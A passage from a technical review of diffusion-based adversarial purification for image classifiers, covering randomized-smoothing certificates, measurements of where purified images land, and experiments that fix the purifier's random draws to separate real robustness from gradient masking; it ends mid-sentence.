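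Many short passes do less damage than one long pass mainly because they add less noise. Since $\beta(t)$ rises with time, the early steps of the schedule add the least. One of LoRID's CIFAR-10 settings runs 24 passes of 20 steps. On the same schedule, a single pass of 480 steps would add noise with a standard deviation of 3.1, while each 20-step pass adds 0.077. The variances of the 24 passes sum to that of a single noise draw with a standard deviation of 0.38, which is close to DiffPure's 0.34. In terms of noise, the fair comparison is therefore with DiffPure's usual 100 steps.

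With an exact score, each short pass moves the image to a random natural image close by. Many passes form a random walk over natural images. Like the Langevin chains of the energy-based purifiers, this walk erases the class as well as the perturbation if it runs for too long.

LoRID kept 59.14% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with those 24 passes, although another table in the paper gives 54.14%. Its clean accuracy was 84.20%, about five points below DiffPure's. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare the 59.14% with 46.88% for DiffPure, but the two figures may come from attacks of different strength. Sun and colleagues measured DiffPure at 66.73% under AutoAttack and 47.98% under PGD with EOT, and *NADD* lists 63.06% and 46.84%. LoRID shows no gain over the AutoAttack figures. The attacker's gradient must also pass through 480 network evaluations, over which it can easily vanish or explode,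 so a stronger attack might lower LoRID's accuracy further.

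## Certificates: what noise, denoising and voting guarantee

The accuracy guarantee in the previous section holds for any purifier and any attacker, but at DiffPure's noise level it is too weak to be useful against the usual CIFAR-10 attack. *Randomised smoothing* uses the same idea to give a stronger guarantee, but only for smaller perturbations. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. Lengths in this section are again on the 0-to-1 colour scale.

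### The radius of a vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define the smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the top label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. They prove that $g$ then returns the same label for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

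$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

To see why, picture the noisy copies of $x$ as a Gaussian cloud. The base classifier gives the top label to some region that contains a share $p$ of the cloud. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud, and the attacker wants as much of it as possible to leave that region. Among all regions that contain a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses most is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$, with the cloud moving straight towards the boundary. In that case the share falls to

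$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. No real classifier with the same $p$ can do worse than this half-space, so the label is safe.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.25\times1.28 = 0.32$. A perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a length of 1.74, more than five times that radius. At this noise level, the certificate would cover such a perturbation only if the base classifier mislabelled fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies.

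Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the bound on $p$ is only 0.99993 and the radius is $3.8\sigma$. The largest possible certified radius is therefore 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.65 at DiffPure's CIFAR-10 noise level of 0.17.

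More noise raises this limit but makes images harder to classify. *Certified accuracy* at a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. Unlike robust accuracy, it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the alternative of putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier $f$, so $f$ can be the denoiser and the classifier together.

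*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. The method adds noise to the image, finds the diffusion time with the same noise level, and scales the image to match the model's training inputs. For $\sigma = 0.25$, that time would be about 0.14 on DiffPure's schedule. The model then estimates the clean image in a single step, which amounts to applying Tweedie's formula once. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

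One denoising step produced blurry but mostly faithful images, and worked better than the full random reverse process, which produced sharper images but tended to "hallucinate" details from other objects. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each random step destroys some information about the original by adding fresh noise. A deterministic sampler with 18 steps avoided this problem. With noise of $\sigma = 1$, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 network evaluations per image.

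DensePure keeps the random reverse process and handles its variability by voting. For each noisy copy, Xiao and colleagues run the reverse process 40 times, with ten steps per run, and take the most common label. That label counts as one vote in the final vote across noisy copies. Using more steps per run raised certified accuracy with the inner vote but lowered it without.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using the best of three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1) for each radius. Xiao and colleagues also reran the one-step method on their own 500 test images.

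| Dataset | Radius | Classifier trained on noise (2019) | One-step denoising (2022) | One-step denoising, rerun | DensePure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61 | 76.7 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 37.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 42.2 |
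| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12 | 13.1 | 19.0 | 25.8 |

Some of the improvement since 2019 comes from the classifiers in the diffusion experiments, which had trained on much larger datasets. With a WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, the one-step method certified 55.7% at radius 0.5 instead of 63.0%, still well above the 43% from 2019.

DensePure's lead on CIFAR-10 is also less certain than it appears in the table. At radius 0.5, the rerun of the one-step method scored seven points below the original result, a gap larger than the sampling error of about two points. Compared with the original figures, DensePure gains almost nothing at the two smaller radii. On ImageNet, the rerun scored higher than the original, and DensePure still beat the rerun at every radius.

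DensePure's gain requires much more computation than the one-step method, which uses 100,000 noisy copies for each CIFAR-10 certificate and 10,000 for each ImageNet certificate. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on one A100 graphics processor, so a certificate takes about two minutes. ImageNet copies took 1.5 seconds each, or about four hours per certificate. DensePure runs the diffusion model 400 times per copy, so at the same CIFAR-10 speed, one certificate would take roughly half a day.

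### ADP's approximate certificates

Yoon and colleagues published certificates for ADP in 2021. They reported higher certified accuracy than Cohen and colleagues at $\sigma = 0.12$ and comparable accuracy at $\sigma = 0.25$, but they used only 100 noisy copies per image and 100 test images.

These are small numbers for a certificate. Even if all 100 copies agree, they support a radius of only $1.5\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence, or 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.25$. Claiming a larger radius would require treating the observed share of votes as the true probability. With 100 test images, the sampling error on an accuracy near 60% is about five percentage points, so a small lead over another method is weak evidence of a real difference.

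Yoon and colleagues also write that their certificates extend to any norm-bounded threat model, but this is true only in a weak sense. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.32 contains an $\ell_\infty$ ball that allows each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by only about 1.5/255.

### Newer certified methods

Work from 2025 has improved on the 2022 figures, largely by adjusting the parts around the diffusion model. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) measured how far one-step denoising leaves an image from its clean original. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance grew steadily with the noise level $\sigma$, both in pixels and on a perceptual measure. Any error in the network's estimate of the noise stays in the denoised image, multiplied by $\sigma$.

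Their remedy leaves the diffusion model unchanged. They search for noise draws whose denoised images most confuse the classifier, then train the classifier on those images. This set records for certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) lets the reverse process use the input repeatedly, but only with added noise and within a fixed privacy budget. This restriction preserves the guarantee, which NADD's unrestricted correction loses. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, increasing the number of inner votes from one to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, both for this method and for DensePure. Voting strengthens the leading label, which helps when that label is usually right.

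*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its base classifiers from diffusion denoisers, but is designed to let the noise variance differ between inputs. The original randomized smoothing theorem requires a fixed variance, so it does not directly cover a purifier such as SSNI, which sets a noise level for each image.

### Why a certificate is no evidence for the manifold argument

The certificate's proof uses only the Gaussian noise and the vote. Suppose a denoiser turned every noisy cat image into a red square and every noisy dog image into a blue one, and the classifier had learned which colour corresponds to which animal. The certificate would be just as valid, even though the squares would be nowhere near the manifold of natural images.

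A better denoiser helps only by raising $p$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the radius from 0.32 to 0.58. Returning a noisy image to the correct part of the manifold can raise $p$, and so can training the classifier to cope with imperfect images. Carlini and colleagues kept the same diffusion model but trained their WideResNet further on denoised images, which raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%.

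The full reverse process, with its many random steps, produced more natural-looking images than one-step denoising, but the classifier recognised the blurry one-step images more often. This result counts against the manifold argument, which has separate premises that purified images look natural and that they keep their original label. Only the second matters for the certificate.

The certificate answers the earlier objection that an attacker can search for inputs where the learned score is badly wrong. Within the certified radius, this search cannot change the outcome of the vote, because the distributions of noisy copies of the attacked and clean images overlap too much. Whatever errors the network makes, shifting the distribution slightly can change each label's share of the vote by at most the amount in the formula.

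### What the certificate does not cover

DiffPure classifies an image after a single purification, and a guarantee for the vote does not carry over to a single run. In the example with $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula guarantees that a single run is right at least 81% of the time for a perturbation of length 0.1, but only about half the time near the edge of the radius, where the vote would still be correct. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly to a single-run system needs only one run to fail.

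Cohen and colleagues have a prediction procedure that needs less computation and abstains when the vote is too close, which happens more often with fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by pushing an image towards the edge of its radius.

The theorem guarantees nothing beyond the radius, and no proof using only $p$ could extend that radius. Cohen and colleagues show that for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same label shares would change its vote. The actual classifier may not, but proving that would require knowing more about its behaviour than $p$.

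This leaves a large gap for standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets. On CIFAR-10, DensePure certifies 37.4% of images at radius 1.0, so it can certify at most that share at 1.74, the radius needed to cover every 8/255 perturbation. On ImageNet, a 4/255 perturbation can have a length of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table. The guarantee also doesn't cover small rotations and distortions that change the pixels by more than the certified length, even if a person would barely notice them.

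### The case for setting certificates aside

Kassis and colleagues exclude certified defences from their study of diffusion purification. They argue that the guarantees apply only to small $\ell_2$ perturbations, require thousands of samples per input, and do not cover imperceptible attacks that exceed the certified radius. They treat majority voting without a certificate as a separate, empirical defence, which a later section covers.

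These are fair reasons not to rely on certificates in practice, especially given how much computation DensePure needs, but they do not weaken the guarantee. Kassis and colleagues' main objection to the manifold argument does not affect it either, because the guarantee holds whatever errors the score network makes. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method with a fine-tuned classifier certifies 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, the standard $\ell_2$ budget, with a 0.1% chance of error in each certificate.

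The objection about compute also applies more to certification than to prediction. Measuring certified accuracy takes 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, but a deployed classifier could vote over far fewer if it abstained when the vote was close. With the one-step denoiser, processing 100 copies would take about an eighth of a second.

Kassis and colleagues run their attacks under the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets or a limit on perceptual distance. These limits all allow perturbations longer than the certified radii, so a successful attack under them does not contradict a certificate.

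## Measurements: where purified images end up

Unlike a certificate, the manifold-restoring argument depends on where purification sends an image, so researchers can test it by comparing images before and after purification. Yuezhang and Wei did this for purifiers of the DiffPure type. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD at 8/255, purified them, and measured how far each one was from its clean original. Purification more than doubled the distance.

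### Distance from the original image

Yuezhang and Wei compared three samplers at 100 steps, which corresponds to DiffPure's $t^*$ of 0.1. DDPM adds random noise in both the forward and the reverse process. The reverse-only sampler skips the forward noise and starts denoising from the attacked image. DDIM adds the forward noise but adds none in the reverse process. Lengths are on the 0-to-1 colour scale, and each cell gives the value before and after purification.

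| Sampler | $\ell_2$ distance | Largest change to one colour value | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 → 3.64 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.15 → 3.08 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.08 → 2.81 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

With DDPM, the forward noise takes the image to a distance of about 9.0, and the reverse process reduces this to 3.6. The purifier removes most of the noise it added, but what remains is still larger than the attack. On ImageNet, under a BPDA attack at 4/255, the distance rose from 3.5 to 61 and then fell to 17.7.

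The attack has little to do with this. When Yuezhang and Wei replaced it with random noise of about the same length, the distance rose from 1.00 to 3.60, almost exactly as before. Purification reduced the distance only for much larger perturbations. Random noise of length 4.02 ended at 3.82, and noise of length 16.05 ended at 9.31. (The published table labels the 4.02 row as noise of 16/255, but the length fits 32/255.)

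Yuezhang and Wei suggest that clean images may not lie at peaks of the density that the model has learned. But even a perfect model would move them. Take a clean image $x$ and its noised version $x_t$. An exact reverse process returns a random draw $\hat{x}$ from the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, each with the correct probability. The original $x$ is itself a draw from that same distribution. Two independent draws from one distribution differ, in mean square, by twice its variance, so

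$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}-x\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big\|x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid x_t]\big\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is twice the squared error of Tweedie's estimate, which is the smallest error any denoiser can achieve. If the DDPM model were exact, a distance of 3.6 would put that smallest error at about 2.5, more than twice the length of the attack. At this noise level, then, no purifier that receives only the noised image could be expected to bring a typical image closer to its original than the attacked image was. The increase in distance comes from adding noise and doesn't indicate a poor score model.

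### Similarity and distribution

Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large pixel distance without making the image look different. Yuezhang and Wei therefore also measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. SSIM fell for all three samplers. But it also compares images position by position, so using it does not fully solve the problem with shifts.

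They also compared images using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, whose internal representation depends more on content than on exact pixels. Ten steps of DDPM brought attacked images slightly closer to their originals in this representation, reducing the cosine distance by 0.029. A hundred steps increased the distance by 0.016, and 150 steps by 0.033. Ten steps preserved content best by this measure but gave almost no protection. When attacker and defender used the same random draws, accuracy was 0.1% at ten steps and 35.3% at 150.

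The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images instead of pairs. It measures the distance between the sets using the mean and covariance of the features that a trained network computes for each image. Purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean images, which fits the idea that it makes attacked images more typical of the data.

But a lower FID did not always come with higher robustness. For DDPM, more steps improved both. The reverse-only sampler had its best FID (0.150) at 20 steps, where its accuracy under the same test was 3.5%. At 150 steps, its FID was worse (0.201), but its accuracy was 43.0%. At 100 steps, it had the worst FID of the three samplers and the highest accuracy.

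FID is only a rough substitute for the divergence in DiffPure's convergence theorem, and Yuezhang and Wei used a reduced set of features because they had few attacked images. Still, one would expect this result from a measure that ignores labels and does not track individual images.

### Contraction around a displaced centre

These distances are measured from a purified image to its clean original. The earlier finding that purification contracts image space concerns the distance between two images after both have been purified, so the two results need not conflict.

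To separate them, Yuezhang and Wei randomly perturbed a clean image to form a neighbourhood with a radius of 1.00, then purified every image in it with the same noise draws. The outputs formed a cluster with a radius of 0.24. Its centre is close to the purified version of the clean image, which Yuezhang and Wei call the *anchor point*. The anchor point is several times further from the original than the attacked image was. Purification thus moves a clean image and its attacked version a long way, but leaves them much closer to each other than they began.

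When each run draws fresh noise, the outputs spread to a radius of 3.28, so two runs on the same input typically land about 4.6 apart, more than four times the length of the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of attacks on purifiers based on image compression, shows three visibly different outputs of a diffusion purifier for one input.

Varying both the input and the noise gave nearly the same spread as varying the noise alone. Yuezhang and Wei calculate that the random draws contribute about 170 times as much variance to the output as the perturbation. Most of the measured distance from the clean image therefore comes from the random draws. Given a spread of 3.28 and a typical distance of 3.60, the average of many outputs should lie only about 1.5 from the clean image.

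### The compression rate and robust accuracy

Let $f_\xi$ be the purifier with its noise draws fixed at $\xi$. In this notation, the compression rate for a clean image $x_0$ and a perturbation $\eta$ is

$$c = \frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

Yuezhang and Wei measure how much purification shrinks distances between images. They average the ratio of the distance after purification to the distance before it over random perturbations, which requires no gradients. For DDPM at 100 steps the average is 0.231, and it hardly changed with the random seed or with the size of the perturbation up to 16/255. Most of the shrinkage comes from the reverse process, since the forward process shrinks distances by no more than about a tenth.

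The next table lists the average compression rate and the robust accuracy at 8/255 when attacker and defender use the same draws. It is ordered from the weakest contraction to the strongest.

| Compression rate | Robust accuracy (%) | Sampler | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | 0.1 | DDIM | 10 |
| 0.552 | 0.1 | DDPM | 10 |
| 0.499 | 0.4 | DDIM | 20 |
| 0.461 | 0.6 | Reverse-only | 10 |
| 0.420 | 1.0 | DDPM | 20 |
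| 0.364 | 2.2 | DDIM | 50 |
| 0.355 | 3.5 | Reverse-only | 20 |
| 0.299 | 8.6 | DDPM | 50 |
| 0.281 | 10.9 | DDIM | 100 |
| 0.248 | 18.5 | Reverse-only | 50 |
| 0.241 | 15.6 | DDIM | 150 |
| 0.231 | 23.7 | DDPM | 100 |
| 0.201 | 35.3 | DDPM | 150 |
| 0.195 | 34.9 | Reverse-only | 100 |
| 0.177 | 43.0 | Reverse-only | 150 |

Different samplers with similar compression rates have similar accuracy. DDPM at 150 steps has a rate of 0.201 and an accuracy of 35.3%, and the reverse-only sampler at 100 steps has a rate of 0.195 and an accuracy of 34.9%. All fifteen points lie close to a single sigmoid curve. Accuracy stays near zero until the rate falls to about 0.3 and then climbs steeply.

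The shape of the curve comes from the classifier. Every image has a margin $m$, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the undefended classifier get it wrong. If purification shrinks an attack of size $\epsilon$ to $c\,\epsilon$, the image survives when its margin is larger than that:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx \Pr(m > c\,\epsilon).$$

Yuezhang and Wei estimated the margins by searching for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. The margins followed a bell curve, plus a spike at zero for images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. This distribution produces the sigmoid, because as $c\,\epsilon$ grows from zero, few images fail at first, then many within a narrow range, until hardly any are left to fail. At $c=0$, the curve's height is the clean accuracy.

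DDPM with 100 steps reduces an attack of 8/255 to the equivalent of about 1.8/255 on an undefended classifier. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier withstands an attack of that size on roughly a quarter of images. With ten steps, the remaining attack is about 4.4/255, which is enough to fool the classifier almost every time.

Yuezhang and Wei used the same formula to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. From margins measured at the anchor points, they predicted accuracies at 100 steps of 26.0% for DDPM, 40.9% for the reverse-only sampler and 10.6% for DDIM. The measured accuracies were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

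The agreement is good, but this may be partly because errors from two simplifications cancel. The formula assumes that purification shrinks an attack as much as it shrinks random noise, although an attacker can look for directions that shrink less. It also assumes that what survives can point in the classifier's weakest direction, although contraction may have removed that component. The overestimate for the reverse-only sampler suggests that the first error can outweigh the second. The curve is also steep near a rate of 0.2, so a small error in the rate there has a large effect.

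On ImageNet the prediction looks less accurate. The compression rate of 0.147 for DDPM implies 42.2% robust accuracy, but a BPDA attack with fixed draws had already reduced robust accuracy with the same diffusion model to 29.5%. Clean accuracy also differs between the two experiments (73.6% and 68.5%), so their settings may not match exactly.

On this account, robustness requires a purifier that brings attacked and clean images together at an anchor point that the classifier labels correctly. Contraction alone is not enough, because a purifier that returned the same picture for every input would have a compression rate of zero and be useless. The anchor point does not have to be a natural image or close to the original, so the account does not depend on a manifold.

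### Which components survive

The manifold is still relevant to which parts of a perturbation the purifier shrinks. Yuezhang and Wei call a direction off-manifold if the score changes quickly along it and on-manifold if it changes slowly. When they tracked a random perturbation, the strong early contraction described earlier matched their derived rate for off-manifold directions. The rate then rose towards the on-manifold value, which is close to 1. This is the pattern to expect if the purifier removes the off-manifold component first and leaves the on-manifold component almost unchanged.

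The overall compression rate gives a rough check. A purifier that removed everything except $k$ of the 3,072 directions, and left those untouched, would shrink a random perturbation to $\sqrt{k/3072}$ of its length. For the 40 on-manifold directions in Yuezhang and Wei's Gaussian simulation, that is 0.11. The measured 0.231 would require about 160 preserved directions, or fewer if some of the off-manifold component also survives, and the two cases can't be told apart from the average rate alone.

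The experiment shows that the purifier contracts very little in some directions. Yuezhang and Wei define these directions by the behaviour of the score, so these may not be the directions in which natural images vary. They tracked a random perturbation, so the experiment does not show how much of an actual attack lies along these directions.

### Response maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, examined purifiers one colour value at a time. They purified each image ten times and averaged the results to get a baseline. They then made five altered copies of the image, moving every colour value up or down at random by 16/255, and purified and averaged each copy the same way. The purifier's response is the difference between each copy's average and the baseline.

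A colour value counts as purified if all five responses are within 2/255, and as smooth if all five are larger than that and have the same sign, even though the input moved in both directions. Otherwise it counts as sensitive, meaning that the output still depends on the perturbation in a way an attacker might use.

Across filters, image compression and diffusion models, Wang and colleagues found more smooth locations than purified ones. They conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it into a consistent direction. Simple filters and JPEG compression changed clean images only slightly, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes, which agrees with the distance measurements.

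The maps are weaker evidence for diffusion purifiers than for deterministic ones. Yuezhang and Wei measured outputs on ImageNet that scatter so much that an average of ten runs would still vary by roughly 3/255 per colour value, more than the 2/255 threshold. All five responses also share one baseline, so if it is unusually high, they are all negative whatever the perturbation did. With scatter of that size, about one location in eight would count as smooth by chance alone, and fewer than one in a hundred as purified.

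The threshold for the "purified" label is also strict. At the ImageNet compression rate of 0.147, a change of 16/255 would typically shrink to about 2.4/255, so a purifier could remove most of a perturbation and still fail to meet the threshold. A response map with the noise draws fixed would distinguish smoothing from scatter.

### Distance from the manifold

Defenders of the manifold-restoring argument can reply that purification only has to reach some natural image of the same class, not the original image. But Nie and colleagues, as quoted by Yuezhang and Wei, make the stronger claim of "recovering clean images from the adversarial examples", which the measurements contradict at the usual noise level. The measurements also contradict the milder claim that a purified image is closer to its original than the attacked image was.

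Other descriptions of purification do not require the image to return to its starting point. *NAPPure* describes an ascent in probability density, and *NADD* uses the term "purification error" for a purified image that belongs to the data distribution but has the wrong class. Under both descriptions, a purified image can be far from the original as long as it is a natural image. With DDPM at 100 steps, the classifier still labelled about 86% of clean images correctly after purification, so most of them had moved without losing their class.

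Testing the modest version of the argument requires knowing an image's distance from the manifold, which nobody can measure directly for photographs. The usual substitute is the length of the score vector. According to the theory of projection, this length is roughly the distance from the manifold divided by $\sigma^2$ at low noise. In the earlier circle example, the score has length 20.4 at radius 1.2 and 0.5 everywhere on the circle, so the measure cannot detect a perturbation that stays on the manifold.

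Score lengths separate most attacked images from clean ones, and ADP's detection threshold and SSNI's choice of noise level rely on this. Yoon and colleagues found the separation under attacks on the classifier alone, under BPDA, and under an attack that differentiated through one purification step. They did not find it under joint attacks, which also targeted the purifier's output or the score. Sun and colleagues found that lengths measured at different noise levels were inconsistent, so a single length is not a reliable measure of distance. *FlowPure* (2025) applies the same idea to a flow model, which learns a velocity field instead of a score, and reports preliminary results from using the size of the initial velocity to detect attacks.

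This supports the premise that ordinary attacks move images away from the data, but it is weaker evidence on whether purification brings them back. ADP follows the score until it is nearly zero, so a small score after purification would mainly show that the algorithm worked as designed. An independent test would need a measure of naturalness that the purifier does not optimise, such as FID. FID improves after purification, which is modest evidence that the images move back towards the data.

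*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) reports a contrary result. It uses a diffusion model to convert clean and attacked images to noise and back, and a simple classifier trained on the results can easily tell the two groups apart. No classifier could do this if both groups had ended up with the same distribution of natural images. But this kind of inversion usually adds no fresh noise, which makes the process nearly reversible, so traces of the attack should survive. The finding may not apply to DiffPure, which adds random noise that hides much more of the attack.

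The measurements therefore rule out the claim that moving images towards the manifold accounts for robustness by itself, though purification may still move ordinary attacked images in that direction. The reverse-only sampler became more robust between 20 and 150 steps while its images became less typical by FID, and the compression rate predicted the gain. Kassis and colleagues dispute that purification moves images towards the manifold when the attacker can follow gradients through the purifier. They argue that the purified images then follow an adversarial distribution rather than the natural one.

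## Controlled experiments: removing the randomness

If purification works by moving an attacked image back to the manifold, it should work whether or not the attacker can predict the noise. Researchers can test this by giving the attacker the exact random draws the purifier will use. The purifier is then a deterministic function, and any protection that remains can't come from unpredictability. Two independent studies ran this test on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients, and most of the protection disappeared in both.

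### Sharing the random draws

In *Towards Better Adversarial Purification via Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied how much of a DDPM purifier's forward and reverse noise the attacker knew. They used PGD at 8/255 and computed gradients through the whole purifier.

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Forward only | 45.41 |
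| Reverse only | 35.25 |
| Forward and reverse | 16.80 |

The defence lost 1.9 points, barely more than the sampling error, when the attacker knew only the forward noise. It lost 12 points when the attacker knew only the reverse noise, and 30.5 when the attacker knew both. Each source of noise can therefore largely make up for the loss of the other, and the purifier loses most of its robustness only when the attacker knows both.

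The DDIM sampler adds no noise in the reverse process. Its robust accuracy was 42.19% when the attacker did not know the forward noise and, according to figures in *PurSAMERE*, 4.98% when the attacker knew it. This is hard to reconcile with Nie and colleagues' explanation that forward noise washes out the perturbation. Both samplers add the same kind of forward noise, so revealing it should have affected them in much the same way.

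Under the same attack, the classifier scored 0% without a purifier and 16.80% with DDPM. DDPM therefore helps, but much less than the usual tests suggest.

### An earlier test with the opposite conclusion

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had already tested DiffPure with fixed noise in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They reset the random seed before each prediction and attacked with AutoAttack's version of PGD. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from deterministic denoising, and advised designers to avoid randomness where possible.

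The attack appears to have been weak. With fresh noise, it left accuracy at 88%, barely below DiffPure's clean accuracy of about 89%. The experiment used DiffPure's published code, and the adjoint method in the original DiffPure evaluation is known to weaken attacks. Alternating between just three noise patterns was enough to restore accuracy to 88%, even though an attacker could easily average over three patterns.

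Lucas and colleagues also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but the reverse process adds noise too. If their seed did not control that noise, their test resembles the forward-only setting above, where accuracy hardly changed.

### Replication and decomposition

Yuezhang and Wei ran their fixed-randomness test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. They computed each random seed from a base seed, the image's position in the dataset and the diffusion step. The noise therefore differed between images and between steps, but was identical each time the purifier processed the same image.

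| Dataset and attack | Fresh draws (%) | Fresh draws, attacker uses EOT (%) | Shared draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, BPDA at 4/255 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.0% with fresh draws and 85.8% with fixed ones, so fixing the noise does not in itself make the purifier worse. The CIFAR-10 figures are higher than those of Liu and colleagues, possibly because the attack moved less. It took 40 steps of one thirtieth of the budget each, while theirs took 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each. The ImageNet result is probably too high as well, because the attack used BPDA instead of exact gradients, which would have taken too much computation.

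Yuezhang and Wei use these results to split robust accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{Robust}[f] = \text{Robust}[f_{\xi_{\text{test}}}] + \text{Residual}[\xi_{\text{test}},\xi_{\text{attack}}].$$

Here $\xi_{\text{test}}$ is the set of random draws the purifier uses, and $\xi_{\text{attack}}$ is the set the attacker uses to build the perturbation. The first term is the accuracy when the two are the same, which the compression rate predicts fairly well. The remainder is the accuracy the defence gains when they differ. Under plain PGD on CIFAR-10, the 71.9% accuracy splits into 23.7 points from the first term and a remainder of 48.2. With EOT the remainder shrinks to 35.6, so its size depends on the attack as well as on the purifier.

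This equation holds by definition, so it cannot show what the remainder consists of. Yuezhang and Wei regard the remainder as gradient masking, meaning that the randomness keeps the attacker from finding perturbations that would work.

### Why EOT acts like a transfer attack

EOT is supposed to remove this kind of masking, but its perturbation targets the average of many purifiers, while the system classifies the image after a single run with new random draws. Yuezhang and Wei therefore call EOT a *transfer attack*, one built against one model and used against another.

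In a test of this idea, perturbations were built for one fixed set of random draws and tried on another. Accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, not far above the 71.9% and 63.7% under ordinary attacks with fresh draws. An ordinary attack on a randomised purifier therefore lowers accuracy only slightly more than an attack that targets the wrong set of draws.

The perturbations also differ. Those computed for two different sets of draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. An EOT perturbation, computed by averaging over 15 draws at each step, had a similarity of 0.17 to the perturbation for the draws actually used. Two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so attacks for different draws have only a little in common.

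A short calculation suggests how far more averaging could help. Let $\eta_\xi$ be the attack direction for draws $\xi$, scaled to length 1, and let $m$ be the mean of these directions over all draws. For two independent sets of draws,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \eta_\xi,\eta_{\xi'}\rangle = \|m\|^2.$$

The average similarity between a unit vector $u$ and the attack directions is $\langle u,m\rangle$, where $m$ is the mean attack direction, and it cannot exceed $\|m\|$. With a pairwise similarity of 0.08, $\|m\|$ is about 0.29. Averaging 15 independent directions would give a similarity of about 0.22, and averaging more could not raise it above 0.29. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attacks take many steps and the similarities vary a lot between images.

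Liu and colleagues observed a similar levelling-off. As they averaged over more draws, the EOT direction came closer to the fixed-draw direction and robust accuracy fell, but both changes slowed.

### The spherical-cap model

Yuezhang and Wei link this similarity to attack success with a simple geometric model. With the draws fixed, the purifier and classifier form a single function with its own adversarial direction. They assume that such directions are rare, so moving at right angles to one hardly changes the output. They also assume that an image moved along the adversarial direction crosses the decision boundary exactly once, at some distance $\gamma$.

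A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ with similarity $\rho$ to the adversarial direction moves the image a distance $\rho\epsilon$ along it. The attack therefore succeeds when

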